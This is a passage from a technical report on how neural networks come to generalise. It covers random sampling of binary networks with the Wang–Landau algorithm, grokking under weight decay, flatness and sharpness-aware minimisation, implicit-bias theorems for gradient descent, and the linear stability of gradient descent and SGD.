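To estimate how many of these have a given training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It works as follows:

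1. Start with the same estimate g(A, Q) for every combination of accuracies.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor above 1, which makes the algorithm less likely to return to it.
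5. When it has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce the factor and continue.

Common combinations end up with high estimates because the random changes keep leading back to them, so the algorithm can explore rare, perfectly fitting networks that random guessing would never reach. It is still slow, and the longest run took 645 hours. For each training set, Pakman and colleagues found the most common test accuracy among networks that fitted every image. For their smallest network, the table compares this accuracy with the mean accuracy of full-batch gradient descent. The last column shows the error rate of random solutions divided by that of gradient descent.

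| Data | Training images | Random solutions | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

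For all three architectures and both datasets, the gap to gradient descent was smaller with 600 images than with 30. The trend was less regular between 300 and 600 images, and the gap for the deeper network on MNIST grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the dataset grows. They also found that the test accuracies of random solutions vary less as the training set gets larger.

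The conclusion is less clear when the two methods are compared by the ratio of their error rates. On MNIST, gradient descent's error was lower than that of random solutions by a larger fraction with 600 images than with 30. The gap in percentage points shrank partly because both methods were approaching 100% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the relative gap shrank too, so the two methods converged by either measure.

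Pakman and colleagues use this trend to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who estimated volumes for larger training sets by simulating the weights like moving molecules. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, the most common solutions with low training loss generalised as well as those from carefully tuned SGD, or better. In one case this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. Training-set size could explain the conflict, but the two groups also used different networks and methods. A further complication is that Pakman and colleagues used binary weights, which gradient descent can't change in small steps, so they needed a workaround designed for such networks.

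For large networks, the evidence from random sampling is indirect. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M rules out finding a similar language model by guessing weights at random. Small experiments can still show that an architecture makes good solutions common enough to find without gradients. They can also show that SGD favours some solutions for reasons other than the volume of parameter space they occupy, as when training improved networks that already fitted the data. We can't infer from either result how much the architecture and SGD would each contribute with millions of examples.

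Even if Guess and Check and SGD reached equal test accuracy in a large network, that wouldn't show that SGD selects solutions by volume. Two methods can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs, or reach the same function through different weights. Guess and Check measures only how much of the prior lies in a region. Measuring how strongly training concentrates the weights there requires following the training itself.

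## Training runs that move from memorising to generalising

Random sampling shows what kinds of solution exist and how common they are, but not how training gets from one kind to another. In grokking, a single training run first reaches a solution that memorises the training data and, much later, one that also does well on held-out data. The data and the loss function stay the same throughout.

### The original experiments

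Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer to fill in tables of operations such as addition modulo 97. The network received each number as an abstract symbol, so it had to learn from the examples how the symbols are related. Their best-known run used division, with half of the 9,312 possible equations as training data. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy hardly rose above chance until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to match training accuracy. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then fell.

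The delay was so long partly because they left out weight decay in that run, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In their comparison of training methods, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their starting values rather than zero also helped, but less. So a preference for small weights explains part of the benefit but probably not all of it. Generalisation also took longer with less data. On a table of permutations, with 25% to 30% of the equations used for training, each further 1% cut in the data added 40% to 50% to the median time to generalise.

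Cross-entropy still has a nonzero gradient after the memorising network gets every training answer right, so the network is not exactly at a minimum, but it is close enough to count as a minimiser here.

### A slow slide along a line of solutions

The two-weight model from the start of the report can grok. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trained this model on the input (1, 1) with target 2, starting from weights (−1, 1) and adding a weight-decay term λ(w1² + w2²) to the loss.

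The gradient of the training loss changes both weights equally, so the run first goes to about (0, 2), where the training loss is almost zero. If the true rule is x1 + x2, the squared error on the input (1, 0) is still 1. Weight decay then shrinks the difference between the two weights while the training loss keeps their sum near 2, so the weights move along the line of solutions to about (1, 1), where that error is close to zero. With a step size of 0.1, halving the difference takes about 350 steps at λ = 0.01 and about 35 at λ = 0.1. The initial fit takes around ten steps in either case.

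Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that this two-stage pattern occurs generally when weight decay is very weak. The weights first follow the path they would have taken without weight decay, until they reach a set of minimisers. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift along that set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. The theorem assumes very small steps and a smooth loss with a smooth set of minimisers. It excludes cross-entropy classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because the weights would grow for ever without weight decay. Musat proved a similar result for squared error and checked it on small networks learning modular addition. The networks' updates matched the predicted direction most closely while test loss was falling.

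Boursier and colleagues stress that neither theorem implies that the drift improves the test loss. In the two-weight model, if the true rule were 2·x2, the weights (0, 2) would be exactly right, and the same drift to (1, 1) would raise the test loss with no visible change in the training loss.

### Training and test loss against the weight norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) reduced the loss landscape to one dimension, the norm of the weights. They trained the network at a range of fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the final training and test losses. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is typically L-shaped, high when the weights are too small to fit the data and flat near zero beyond a certain norm. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near the corner of the L.

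One can calculate both curves for the two-weight model. The test error in the table is the squared error on the input (1, 0) when the true rule is x1 + x2.

| Norm of the weights | Lowest training loss | Test error at that solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.5 |

A run that starts with large weights quickly reaches the flat part of the L, where the gradient of the training loss is close to zero. Weight decay then moves it slowly to the left, down the right-hand side of the U. If weight decay of strength γ is the only force, the norm shrinks as e^(−γt), so going from the starting norm w₀ to the best norm w_c takes time ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. Halving the norm takes about 0.7 units of time at γ = 1 and 23 at γ = 0.03.

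They tested the prediction on small networks that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. With starting weights at twice the usual scale, these networks never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with weak decay, and sooner with strong decay. The number of steps needed to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, but the number needed to generalise was inversely proportional to it. Networks that started at half the usual scale generalised quickly in every case.

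The picture is simple partly because it leaves a lot out. Each point on the curves is the network that training found at that norm, so the right-hand side of the U does not show that large weights rule out a good solution. For example, rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can greatly increase the norm without changing the network's outputs. Neighbouring points on a curve may also be far apart in weight space, so the curves do not show whether a barrier separates them.

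### Why generalising can take less norm

Moving towards smaller weights helps only if the generalising solution has a smaller norm than the memorising one. Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed an explanation for why it would in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They treat the network as containing two circuits, one that memorises the training examples and one that applies the general rule. A circuit is more efficient if it needs a smaller weight norm to produce output scores of a given size. Cross-entropy rewards large scores for the right answer and weight decay penalises large weights, so training with both gradually makes the network rely more on the efficient circuit. In their account, the generalising circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn, which explains the delay before the network generalises.

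A memorising circuit has to store every example, so it should need more norm as the training set grows, while a circuit that implements a rule should need the same amount. The paper tested this on networks that contained only one of the two circuits, varying the weight decay and the size of the dataset. With more data, memorising networks needed larger norms to reach the same output scores, and generalising networks did not. But memorising networks varied widely in norm, and at the extremes some were more efficient than the generalising ones.

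If memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows and generalising does not, there is a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. This also predicts that a network that has grokked can return to memorising if training continues on a smaller dataset. Varma, Shah and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking.

But the number of examples doesn't fully measure how much information a training set contains. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* reproduced grokking on addition modulo 97 with a random half of the sums as training data. It then kept the network, settings and amount of data the same, but split the sums so that a + b and b + a were always in the same set, either training or validation. Validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions. Grokking gradually returned as the share of pairs kept together fell towards 70%.

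A random split keeps only about half of the pairs together, so about 75% of the pairs have at least one of their two sums in the training set, compared with 50% under the symmetric split. A network that learns only that order doesn't matter can also answer about half of a random validation set from memory. Some of the improvement in the standard experiment may therefore come from learning this symmetry rather than addition. However, later experiments, described below, produced grokking with only 30% of the unordered pairs.

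### Whether the run crosses a barrier

A network that slides along a line of solutions doesn't have to escape a minimum, but Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe one that does in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic with 30% of the data, and plotted the losses along straight lines from the network's weights at various stages to its weights just after grokking. The training loss had two separate low points, and the validation loss was low at only one of them. They describe the network as sitting in the bad minimum until it "breaks free". Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the memorising stage as slow progress through a disturbed valley of bad solutions, which suggests that the network moves along the valley floor rather than over a barrier.

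The plots aren't enough to decide between the two descriptions, because a ridge on a straight line doesn't rule out a low-loss path around it. Notsawo and colleagues themselves urge care in reading such low-dimensional plots.

The training run is better evidence, because it is a path from the memorising solution to the generalising one. If the training loss stays near zero throughout, the run has followed a low-loss path. In practice the training loss often has sudden spikes, which researchers call slingshots. Thilak and colleagues reported in 2022 that grokking occurs almost only at the onset of such spikes. At these points, Notsawo and colleagues saw the weights change abruptly and the lowest curvature turn negative, so a run may well jump over small loss barriers. But the spikes also appeared with the symmetric split, where the network never generalised, so they are not enough to cause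 the transition. They don't seem to be necessary either, since the two-weight model makes the transition smoothly without them.

Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, built a training method on the assumption that the network drifts. It first trains without weight decay until the network fits the data. It then turns on weight decay, together with momentum set to

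β = 1 − 2√(λη),

where β is the share of the previous step that carries over into the next, λ is the weight decay and η is the step size. This value is called critical damping, and it makes the weights settle as fast as possible without overshooting. In directions where the training loss is flat, the number of steps needed falls from the order of 1/(λη) to the order of 1/√(λη). If λ and η are both 0.01, that is a reduction from the order of 10,000 steps to the order of 100, with β = 0.98.

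On modular addition with a fixed training budget, the method reached 95.1% test accuracy, averaged over ten seeds. Adam reached 70.1%, with wide variation between runs, and AdamW, Muon and plain SGD all stayed below 2%. In a two-dimensional projection, the method's path runs through the flat region of low training loss towards smaller norms. These results fit the idea of drift, because a method designed to move along flat directions should not help much if a loss barrier were the main obstacle. But they don't prove it, since the theory approximates the loss near the memorising solution by a quadratic valley and so assumes there is no barrier. The scores below 2% also show only that those methods had not generalised within the budget.

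Drift therefore explains grokking well when weight decay is weak and the loss is smooth. In transformers trained with cross-entropy and adaptive optimisers, some jumping may also occur during loss spikes, but nobody has shown that the network must cross a high barrier.

### The learning rate can decide the outcome

When training data are scarce, the learning rate can determine whether a run ends in a memorising or a generalising solution. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 127, using 3,225 (20%) of the 16,129 possible sums. With Adam, the network found a generalising solution at a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.002 but memorised at 0.005.

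Tian's explanation follows the hidden units. At first they hardly change from their random starting weights, and the output layer learns to fit the training labels using whatever they happen to compute. This is the memorising stage. Once it is under way, the gradient that reaches the hidden layer carries information about the labels. For a time, each hidden unit then adjusts its own weights w almost independently of the others, climbing the function

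E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖².

Here X contains the training inputs, σ is each unit's activation function, and Ỹ contains the labels minus their averages. E is large when the unit's output over the training set is closely related to the labels.

Tian proved that if the modulus M is odd, σ(x) = x² and all the sums are available, every peak of E is a single-frequency wave over the numbers from 0 to M − 1. A network can combine such features into the exact rule. With complex-valued weights, 2M − 2 hidden units are enough, or 252 for M = 127, whereas storing every sum in a separate unit would take 16,129. The wave-shaped peaks remain with high probability if the training set contains at least on the order of M·log M sums. With much less data, peaks that correspond to memorising can replace them.

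Near the border, both kinds of peak exist, and the memorising ones can be higher. Small steps keep a unit in a wave's basin of attraction, while large steps can take it to a higher peak that doesn't generalise. Across 15 seeds and three moduli, small learning rates were more likely to give generalising solutions near this border.

This is the reverse of the warm-start experiments, in which large steps freed networks from bad solutions. Whether leaving a basin helps depends on how well its solutions generalise compared with the alternatives. Tian also cites a report by Gromov that a large initial learning rate can cause grokking without regularisation. A small learning rate is therefore not a general recipe for good solutions, even in modular arithmetic.

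### Sharpness-aware minimisation with and without weight decay

Since SGD noise and SAM both favour flat regions, flatness might explain why a network moves away from memorising. Harwani tested this in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* by comparing no regularisation, weight decay alone, SAM alone, and SAM with weight decay. The models were one- and two-layer transformers, trained on 30% of the unordered pairs for addition modulo 97 and modulo 113. Each setting had five seeds, and SAM's radius ranged from 0.01 to 1.25. A run counted as generalising once both training and validation accuracy exceeded 99%.

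None of the 20 runs without regularisation generalised, nor did any of the 180 runs with SAM alone. With weight decay, with or without SAM, 198 of 200 runs generalised. Adding SAM to weight decay mostly made the transition come sooner, by a factor of up to four. The table shows the largest curvature (the top Hessian eigenvalue) at the end of training. For SAM with weight decay, it uses the radius that gave the largest speed-up.

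| Network and modulus | No regularisation | SAM alone, all radii | Weight decay alone | SAM with weight decay | Speed-up in epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 97 | 0.0017 | 0.00001 to 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 4.0 |
| One layer, 113 | 0.0021 | 0.00001 to 0.002 | 0.055 | 1.27 | 3.4 |
| Two layers, 97 | 4.1 | 0.0001 to 0.34 | 23,300 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Two layers, 113 | 7.0 | 0.0001 to 0.48 | 59,100 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

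SAM alone thus gave very flat solutions that did not generalise, whereas weight decay gave much sharper ones that did. This is strong evidence that flatness isn't sufficient for generalisation. However, the networks trained with SAM alone did more than memorise, since their average validation accuracy was between 28% and 45%, depending on the setting, compared with about 1% for guessing.

The evidence is weaker for Harwani's conclusion that SAM speeds up the transition by making solutions flatter. In the one-layer networks, SAM with weight decay mostly ended in sharper solutions than weight decay alone, including at the radii that gave the largest speed-ups. The final curvature may differ from the curvature at the moment of transition, and it varied widely between seeds. Very confident networks also look flat under cross-entropy. Without weight decay nothing limits this confidence, so some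 of the flatness in the first two columns may come from large outputs.

The speed-ups are also measured in epochs, not computation. SAM computes two gradients per step, so a fourfold speed-up roughly halves the computation. For the two-layer networks, even the best radius saved little or no computation.

### A memorising and a generalising network with equal curvature

Harwani's two hand-built networks, mentioned earlier, show how flatness can fail to distinguish memorising from generalising. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. Both networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and fit all n training examples exactly.

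The memorising network has one unit for each training example xᵢ, with input weights r·xᵢ, bias −r(d − 1) and output weight yᵢ/r, where r sets the scale. On its own example, the unit receives rd − r(d − 1) = r and the network outputs yᵢ. Any other input differs in at least one place, so the unit receives −r or less and stays off. The network therefore outputs 0 on every input outside the training set.

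The generalising network uses only the first C numbers and has one unit for each of their 2^C possible patterns (four when C = 2). Exactly one unit responds to each input, and its output weight gives the correct product, so the network is right on every possible input.

Take d = 20, C = 2, r = 1 and n = 100. In both networks, exactly one unit is active on each example. The squared gradient of the output is 1 for that unit's output weight, 20 in total for its 20 input weights and 1 for its bias, which adds up to 22. The trace of the Hessian is the average of this sum over the examples, so it is 22 for both networks.

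Each memorising unit contributes 20 + 19² + 1 = 382 to the squared norm, so 100 of them contribute 38,200. Each generalising unit contributes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the four contribute 16. Weight decay therefore strongly favours the generalising network, but a penalty on the trace is the same for both.

The amount of data also affects which solution in this construction has the smaller norm. With C = 10, the network still gives the right answer on every input, but it needs 1,024 units and its squared norm is 94,208, which is more than memorising 100 examples requires. Memorising requires a larger squared norm than this only when there are at least 247 examples, which is the kind of critical dataset size that circuit efficiency predicts.

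The traces are equal only when both networks have the same r. Changing r does not change the outputs, so weight decay would move each network to the r that minimises its norm. The memorising network would then have a squared norm of about 3,900 and a trace of about 410, while the generalising network would have a squared norm of about 14 and a trace of about 37, making it flatter by this measure. At r = 1, the largest eigenvalue gives the opposite ranking. The memorising network has a curvature of 0.22 in each of 100 directions, while the generalising network has a curvature of at least 1 in some direction, because at least 25 examples share a unit. In this example, the ranking by flatness therefore depends on the measure and the scale, but the generalising network has the smaller norm in each of these comparisons.

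The last part of the theorem may explain SAM's speed-up. As weight decay lowers r, the memorising network gets sharper, and its curvature rises from 0.22 to 3.0 by the time r² = 0.07. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.6 can still stay there, because the step size times the curvature is 1.8, below the stability limit of 2. SAM behaves approximately as if each curvature λ were λ(1 + γλ), where γ grows with its radius. With γ = 0.1, the product is 0.6 × 3.9 = 2.34, so training moves away. This happens only after weight decay has raised the curvature, which is consistent with SAM failing on its own. The theorem shows that SAM leaves the memorising network sooner, but not that it then reaches the generalising one. It also uses squared loss, whereas the transformers were trained with cross-entropy.

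### The case that flatness is necessary

Han, Adilova and colleagues argued in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) that a network has to reach a flat region before it can generalise. Harwani recounts that they trained networks with a term that favours sharp solutions, which delayed generalisation and produced something like grokking. The sharp solutions that did generalise challenge their claim, but the failure of SAM alone doesn't, since flatness can be necessary without being sufficient.

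Whether those solutions count as sharp depends on the measure. Han and colleagues use relative flatness, which is smaller for flatter networks:

‖W‖² · average of (1 − ‖p‖²)·‖φ‖²,

where W contains the weights of the final layer, φ is the signal that enters it, and p contains the probabilities the network gives to the possible answers. Harwani objects that this value can change without any change in the answers. For example, suppose a two-class network is 90% sure of every answer. Multiplying W by about 3.1 makes it 99.9% sure. The measure then falls to about a ninth of its value, although the network classifies every input as before.

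By this measure, Harwani's results favour Han and colleagues more than the largest curvatures do. One-layer networks trained with weight decay alone averaged 9 for modulus 113 and 15 for modulus 97, compared with 48 and 27 without regularisation, so the generalising networks were flatter. But networks trained with SAM and weight decay also generalised, mostly with values in the hundreds or thousands. In two-layer networks, weight decay alone gave values in the millions. Flatness at the end of training therefore does not seem necessary for generalisation by either measure. The weaker claim that forcing a network towards sharp regions slows it down is compatible with all these results.

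Generalising doesn't always require a small norm either. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), Zhang, Shang and colleagues used a different optimiser, WanD, and reported generalising solutions to arithmetic tasks at much higher norms than Harwani's networks had when they generalised. Harwani therefore limits the claim about norm to AdamW and SAM with full batches. The norm at which training starts to favour generalising over memorising may depend on the optimiser. Power and colleagues' original run also reached a generalising solution without weight decay.

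### From small arithmetic tasks to ordinary training

Image classifiers rarely grok under ordinary training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking on MNIST by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplying the initial weights by a constant greater than one. They also trained a text classifier on 1,000 film reviews, with initial weights at six times the usual scale. It fitted its training data within 100 steps and began to generalise at around 1,000 steps, though the improvement was less sudden than in arithmetic tasks. A network that predicts a property of molecules generalised late when they tripled its initial weights, even without weight decay. Neither the text classifier nor the molecule network grokked at the standard scale. Holding the weights of an arithmetic network at a small norm almost eliminated grokking.

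Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute the difference between modular arithmetic and MNIST to how much each task depends on finding the right internal representation. A good representation raises test accuracy from chance to 100% in modular arithmetic, but only from roughly 95% to 100% on MNIST. An MNIST network that has only fitted its training images therefore already classifies new images fairly well, and the memorising and generalising solutions are much less distinct than in modular arithmetic.

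More data also removes the memorising stage. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* trained transformers to compute powers modulo 1,997, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. When the numbers were limited to those below 97, many combinations ended in memorising. As the range and the dataset grew, runs that ended this way disappeared, and more of the successful runs improved on training and validation data together. The paper concludes that grokking is a warning that the training set contains too little information for the network, rather than a sign of hidden ability. That seems right as a description of when grokking happens, and it means that arithmetic tasks are a better model of training with scarce data than with plentiful data.

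The experiments with critically damped momentum support the same conclusion. With 10 to 50 MNIST images per class, the method's advantage over other optimisers was greatest with the fewest images. On a leukaemia dataset with many more measurements than patients, it raised test accuracy from about 57% to 80%. But when Muscarnera and colleagues pretrained language models with 14 and 38 million weights on limited text, the link between norm and generalisation was weaker. Adam could reach a smaller norm and still have a higher validation loss, and their method gained only a little from its second stage.

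Harwani's speed-ups also appeared outside arithmetic, in image classifiers and in language models fine-tuned to classify sentiment. In those tasks, networks generally reached a target accuracy sooner with a larger SAM radius, until the radius became too large. The target was sometimes very low, such as 54% for film reviews, where guessing gives 50%. These experiments also don't isolate the effect of weight decay, so the finding that SAM alone leaves a network memorising rests only on modular addition.

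## What theory proves about which minimiser training selects

Weight decay explicitly penalises large weights, and this explains much of grokking. But training often finds a generalising solution without it, and for some simple models one can prove which minimiser training reaches. The proofs also show whether a mechanism selects between basins or moves the weights within one. In this section, a basin is the set of starting points from which training with small steps leads to the same connected set of minimisers.

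### Least squares and the smallest norm

For a linear model with squared loss, all the exact fits lie in one basin, and gradient descent converges to the one nearest its starting point. If it starts from zero, that is the fit with the smallest norm, as in the two-weight example. This happens because each step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, which moves them perpendicular to the set of fits. The proof assumes only that an exact fit exists and that the steps are small enough to converge.

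Muscarnera and colleagues give a formula for how well these fits generalise. It assumes n training examples with independent standard normal inputs, p weights and label noise of variance σ². When n and p are large and n/p = γ is below 1, the expected squared test error of a fit w is about

(1 − γ)‖w*‖² + ‖w − ŵ‖² + σ²γ/(1 − γ),

where w* is the true weight vector, ŵ is the smallest-norm fit, and w differs from ŵ in a random direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged. If γ = 0.5, ‖w*‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the smallest-norm fit has an error of 0.6 and a fit at distance 1 from it has an error of 1.6. Always predicting zero would give 1. The smallest-norm fit is the best choice on average, but it still misses half of the signal, because the data contain no information about half of the directions in weight space.

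Fitting noisy labels this closely does little harm in this setting. According to the formulas of Cheng and colleagues, the smallest-norm fit has only about 0.026 more error than the best possible method. They also show that optimal prediction requires a training error below about 0.015, roughly a seventh of the noise variance.

### Separable classification and the largest margin

A linear classifier predicts one of two classes from the sign of w·x. If some w classifies every training example correctly, scaling it up lowers the cross-entropy loss, so no finite minimiser exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with regression, where training ends at a point in a set of solutions. In classification, the weights grow without bound, so the question is which direction they approach.

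Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered it for smooth, decreasing losses with an exponential tail, which include the usual logistic loss. With a small enough fixed step size, gradient descent from any start follows

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps and ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. Here ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. Its direction is the one with the largest margin, meaning that it keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

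This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once the weights are large, an example with score z contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−z). If the nearest example has a score of 10 and another has a score of 15, the nearest contributes about 148 times as much. The gradient soon comes almost entirely from the nearest examples, which also determine the largest-margin boundary. The starting weights stop mattering because the sum of later updates outgrows them.

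The direction converges very slowly. For almost all datasets, its error shrinks as 1/log t, so halving the error reached after 1,000 steps takes a million steps. Over the same period, the training loss falls about a thousandfold. The boundary can therefore keep improving long after the training loss is tiny. Meanwhile, validation loss may even rise, because growing weights increase the loss on any example the classifier still gets wrong.

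The loss here has no separate basins, but the selected boundary still depends on the method. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam has a different implicit bias. Treating the intercept as one more weight also changes the boundary, because the norm then includes the intercept.

*Position* (2026) describes how, in 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights multiplies the output by a fixed power of the scaling factor. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the margin, measured relative to the size of the weights, grew after the networks had fitted the data. But for networks, the theorem guarantees only that the direction meets the first-order conditions for a largest margin. Several directions can meet them, and the starting weights can determine which one a run approaches.

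### The scale of the initial weights

In a small variation on linear regression, the scale of the initial weights determines which of two very different fits training reaches. A diagonal linear network predicts β1·x1 + β2·x2 + …, as linear regression does, but trains weights uᵢ and vᵢ, where βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². If all the weights start at the same value α, every βᵢ starts at zero, whatever α is.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved that if gradient descent with infinitesimal steps fits the data, it ends at the fit that minimises

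Q(β) = α²·Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

When α is large, Q is nearly proportional to the sum of the squares of the βᵢ, so minimising it favours dense fits that give small weights to many inputs. As α approaches zero, minimising Q becomes equivalent to minimising the sum of the absolute values of the βᵢ (the L1 norm), which favours sparse fits that use few inputs.

Suppose the true rule is x1, so the true β is (1, 0), and the only training example has input (2, 1) and target 2. Every β that fits this example satisfies 2β1 + β2 = 2. Minimising Q under this constraint gives β1 = 2α²·sinh(2ν) and β2 = 2α²·sinh(ν), with ν chosen to satisfy the constraint. The last column shows the squared error on the input (0, 1), whose true value is 0.

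| Starting scale α | β1 | β2 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 0.155 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight itself, so small weights grow exponentially. The first input is twice as large as the second, so the first weight grows at twice the exponential rate and fits the example before the second has grown much. Large initial weights need to change by only a small fraction, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, called the kernel regime.

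How small α has to be depends on the data. For the training input (1.1, 1) with target 1.1, the two exponents are nearly equal. At α = 0.01, β2 is still about 0.32, and reducing it to 0.01 requires an α of about 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues found that deeper versions of the network, with three or more layers, need a much less extreme scale.

When there are many inputs and only r of the d inputs matter, a sparse fit needs far fewer random examples to generalise, on the order of r·log d rather than the d needed by the dense fit. But a larger starting scale is sometimes better. If the true β in the example were (0.8, 0.4), the largest starting scale would recover it exactly.

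In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the fit nearest to its start in weight space. This rule does not hold for the diagonal network, where Woodworth and colleagues calculated that it gives a different function from Q. The balance between layers also affects which fit training selects. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) studies networks in which βᵢ comes from products of an input weight and an output weight. If one weight starts at 199 times the other instead of equal to it, with their product unchanged, the network behaves as if the product had started about 100 times larger.

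In the two-input example, the minimisers form one connected set, so α determines which point within a basin training reaches. Large networks may behave similarly. Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initial scales for deep networks lie close to the edge of the kernel regime. Muscarnera and colleagues varied the initial scale of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Among the networks that fitted the data, test loss grew roughly as the cube of the weight norm. Some of this growth may come from overconfidence, since larger weights increase the cross-entropy loss on wrong answers.

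### Linear stability

So far the steps have been small. A larger step size can make it impossible to stay at some minimisers, even though their gradient is zero. Near a minimiser at x = 0 with curvature a, the loss is about ½ax² and its gradient is ax. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore gives

x_new = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

For a single weight near a minimiser with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimiser by 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so a must be below 2/η. With a = 10 and η = 0.15, the factor is −0.5 and the weight settles. With η = 0.25, the factor is −1.5 and the weight moves away. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent can settle only where the largest curvature is at most 2/η.

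Wu, Ma and E's 2018 paper *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* compared this limit with the largest curvature of networks that gradient descent had fitted to 1,000 images with squared loss.

| Step size | Limit 2/η | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

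Nearly all the networks ended just below the limit, although training with larger steps found much flatter minimisers. Gradient descent therefore avoided minimisers that were too sharp but did not select the flattest. Wu, Ma and E suggest that this may be because sharp minimisers are more numerous.

SGD also requires the curvature to be similar across examples. If the curvatures of the individual examples have mean a and standard deviation s, a step on one random example multiplies the expected squared distance by

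(1 − ηa)² + η²s².

Wu, Ma and E illustrate this with a one-weight model and two training examples. At the minimiser x = 0, both examples have a curvature of 2. At x = 1, their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average 2. With η = 0.7, full gradient descent can settle at either minimiser. But near x = 1, each SGD step multiplies the displacement from x = 1 by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on which example it draws. The expected squared distance grows by a factor of 1.75 per step, so SGD moves away from x = 1 and ends up at x = 0.

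In the general version, the spread of the curvatures can be at most about √B/η for a batch size B much smaller than the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, gradient descent reached solutions with a spread of about 350, while SGD with batches of 4 reached solutions with a spread of about 100, below its limit of 200.

*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* gives a more exact criterion, based on how fast the distance to the minimiser grows or shrinks in the long run, instead of on its average square. In one dimension, this rate is the average of log|1 − ηaᵢ| over the examples, where aᵢ is the curvature of example i. If SGD multiplies the distance by 0.1 or 1.5 with equal probability, the expected square grows, but almost every run still converges, because a typical pair of steps multiplies the distance by 0.15. For sufficiently regular minimisers, training from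 random weights has a positive probability of ending arbitrarily close to a minimiser if and only if it is stable by this criterion.

The stability condition for SGD can exclude solutions where the average loss is very flat. Suppose each of 100 training examples has a curvature of 10 in a direction of its own and none in the others' directions. The Hessian of the average loss then has 100 eigenvalues of 0.1, so full gradient descent is stable up to a step size of 20. SGD on single examples is stable only up to 0.2, because each step follows the loss of one example, which has a curvature of 10. This agrees with a theorem in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), which limits the trace of the Hessian, here 10, to 2/η, where η is the step size. Wu, Zhang and Su (2022) had proved that the Hessian's Frobenius norm has a similar limit, which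 grows as √B/η for batch size B.

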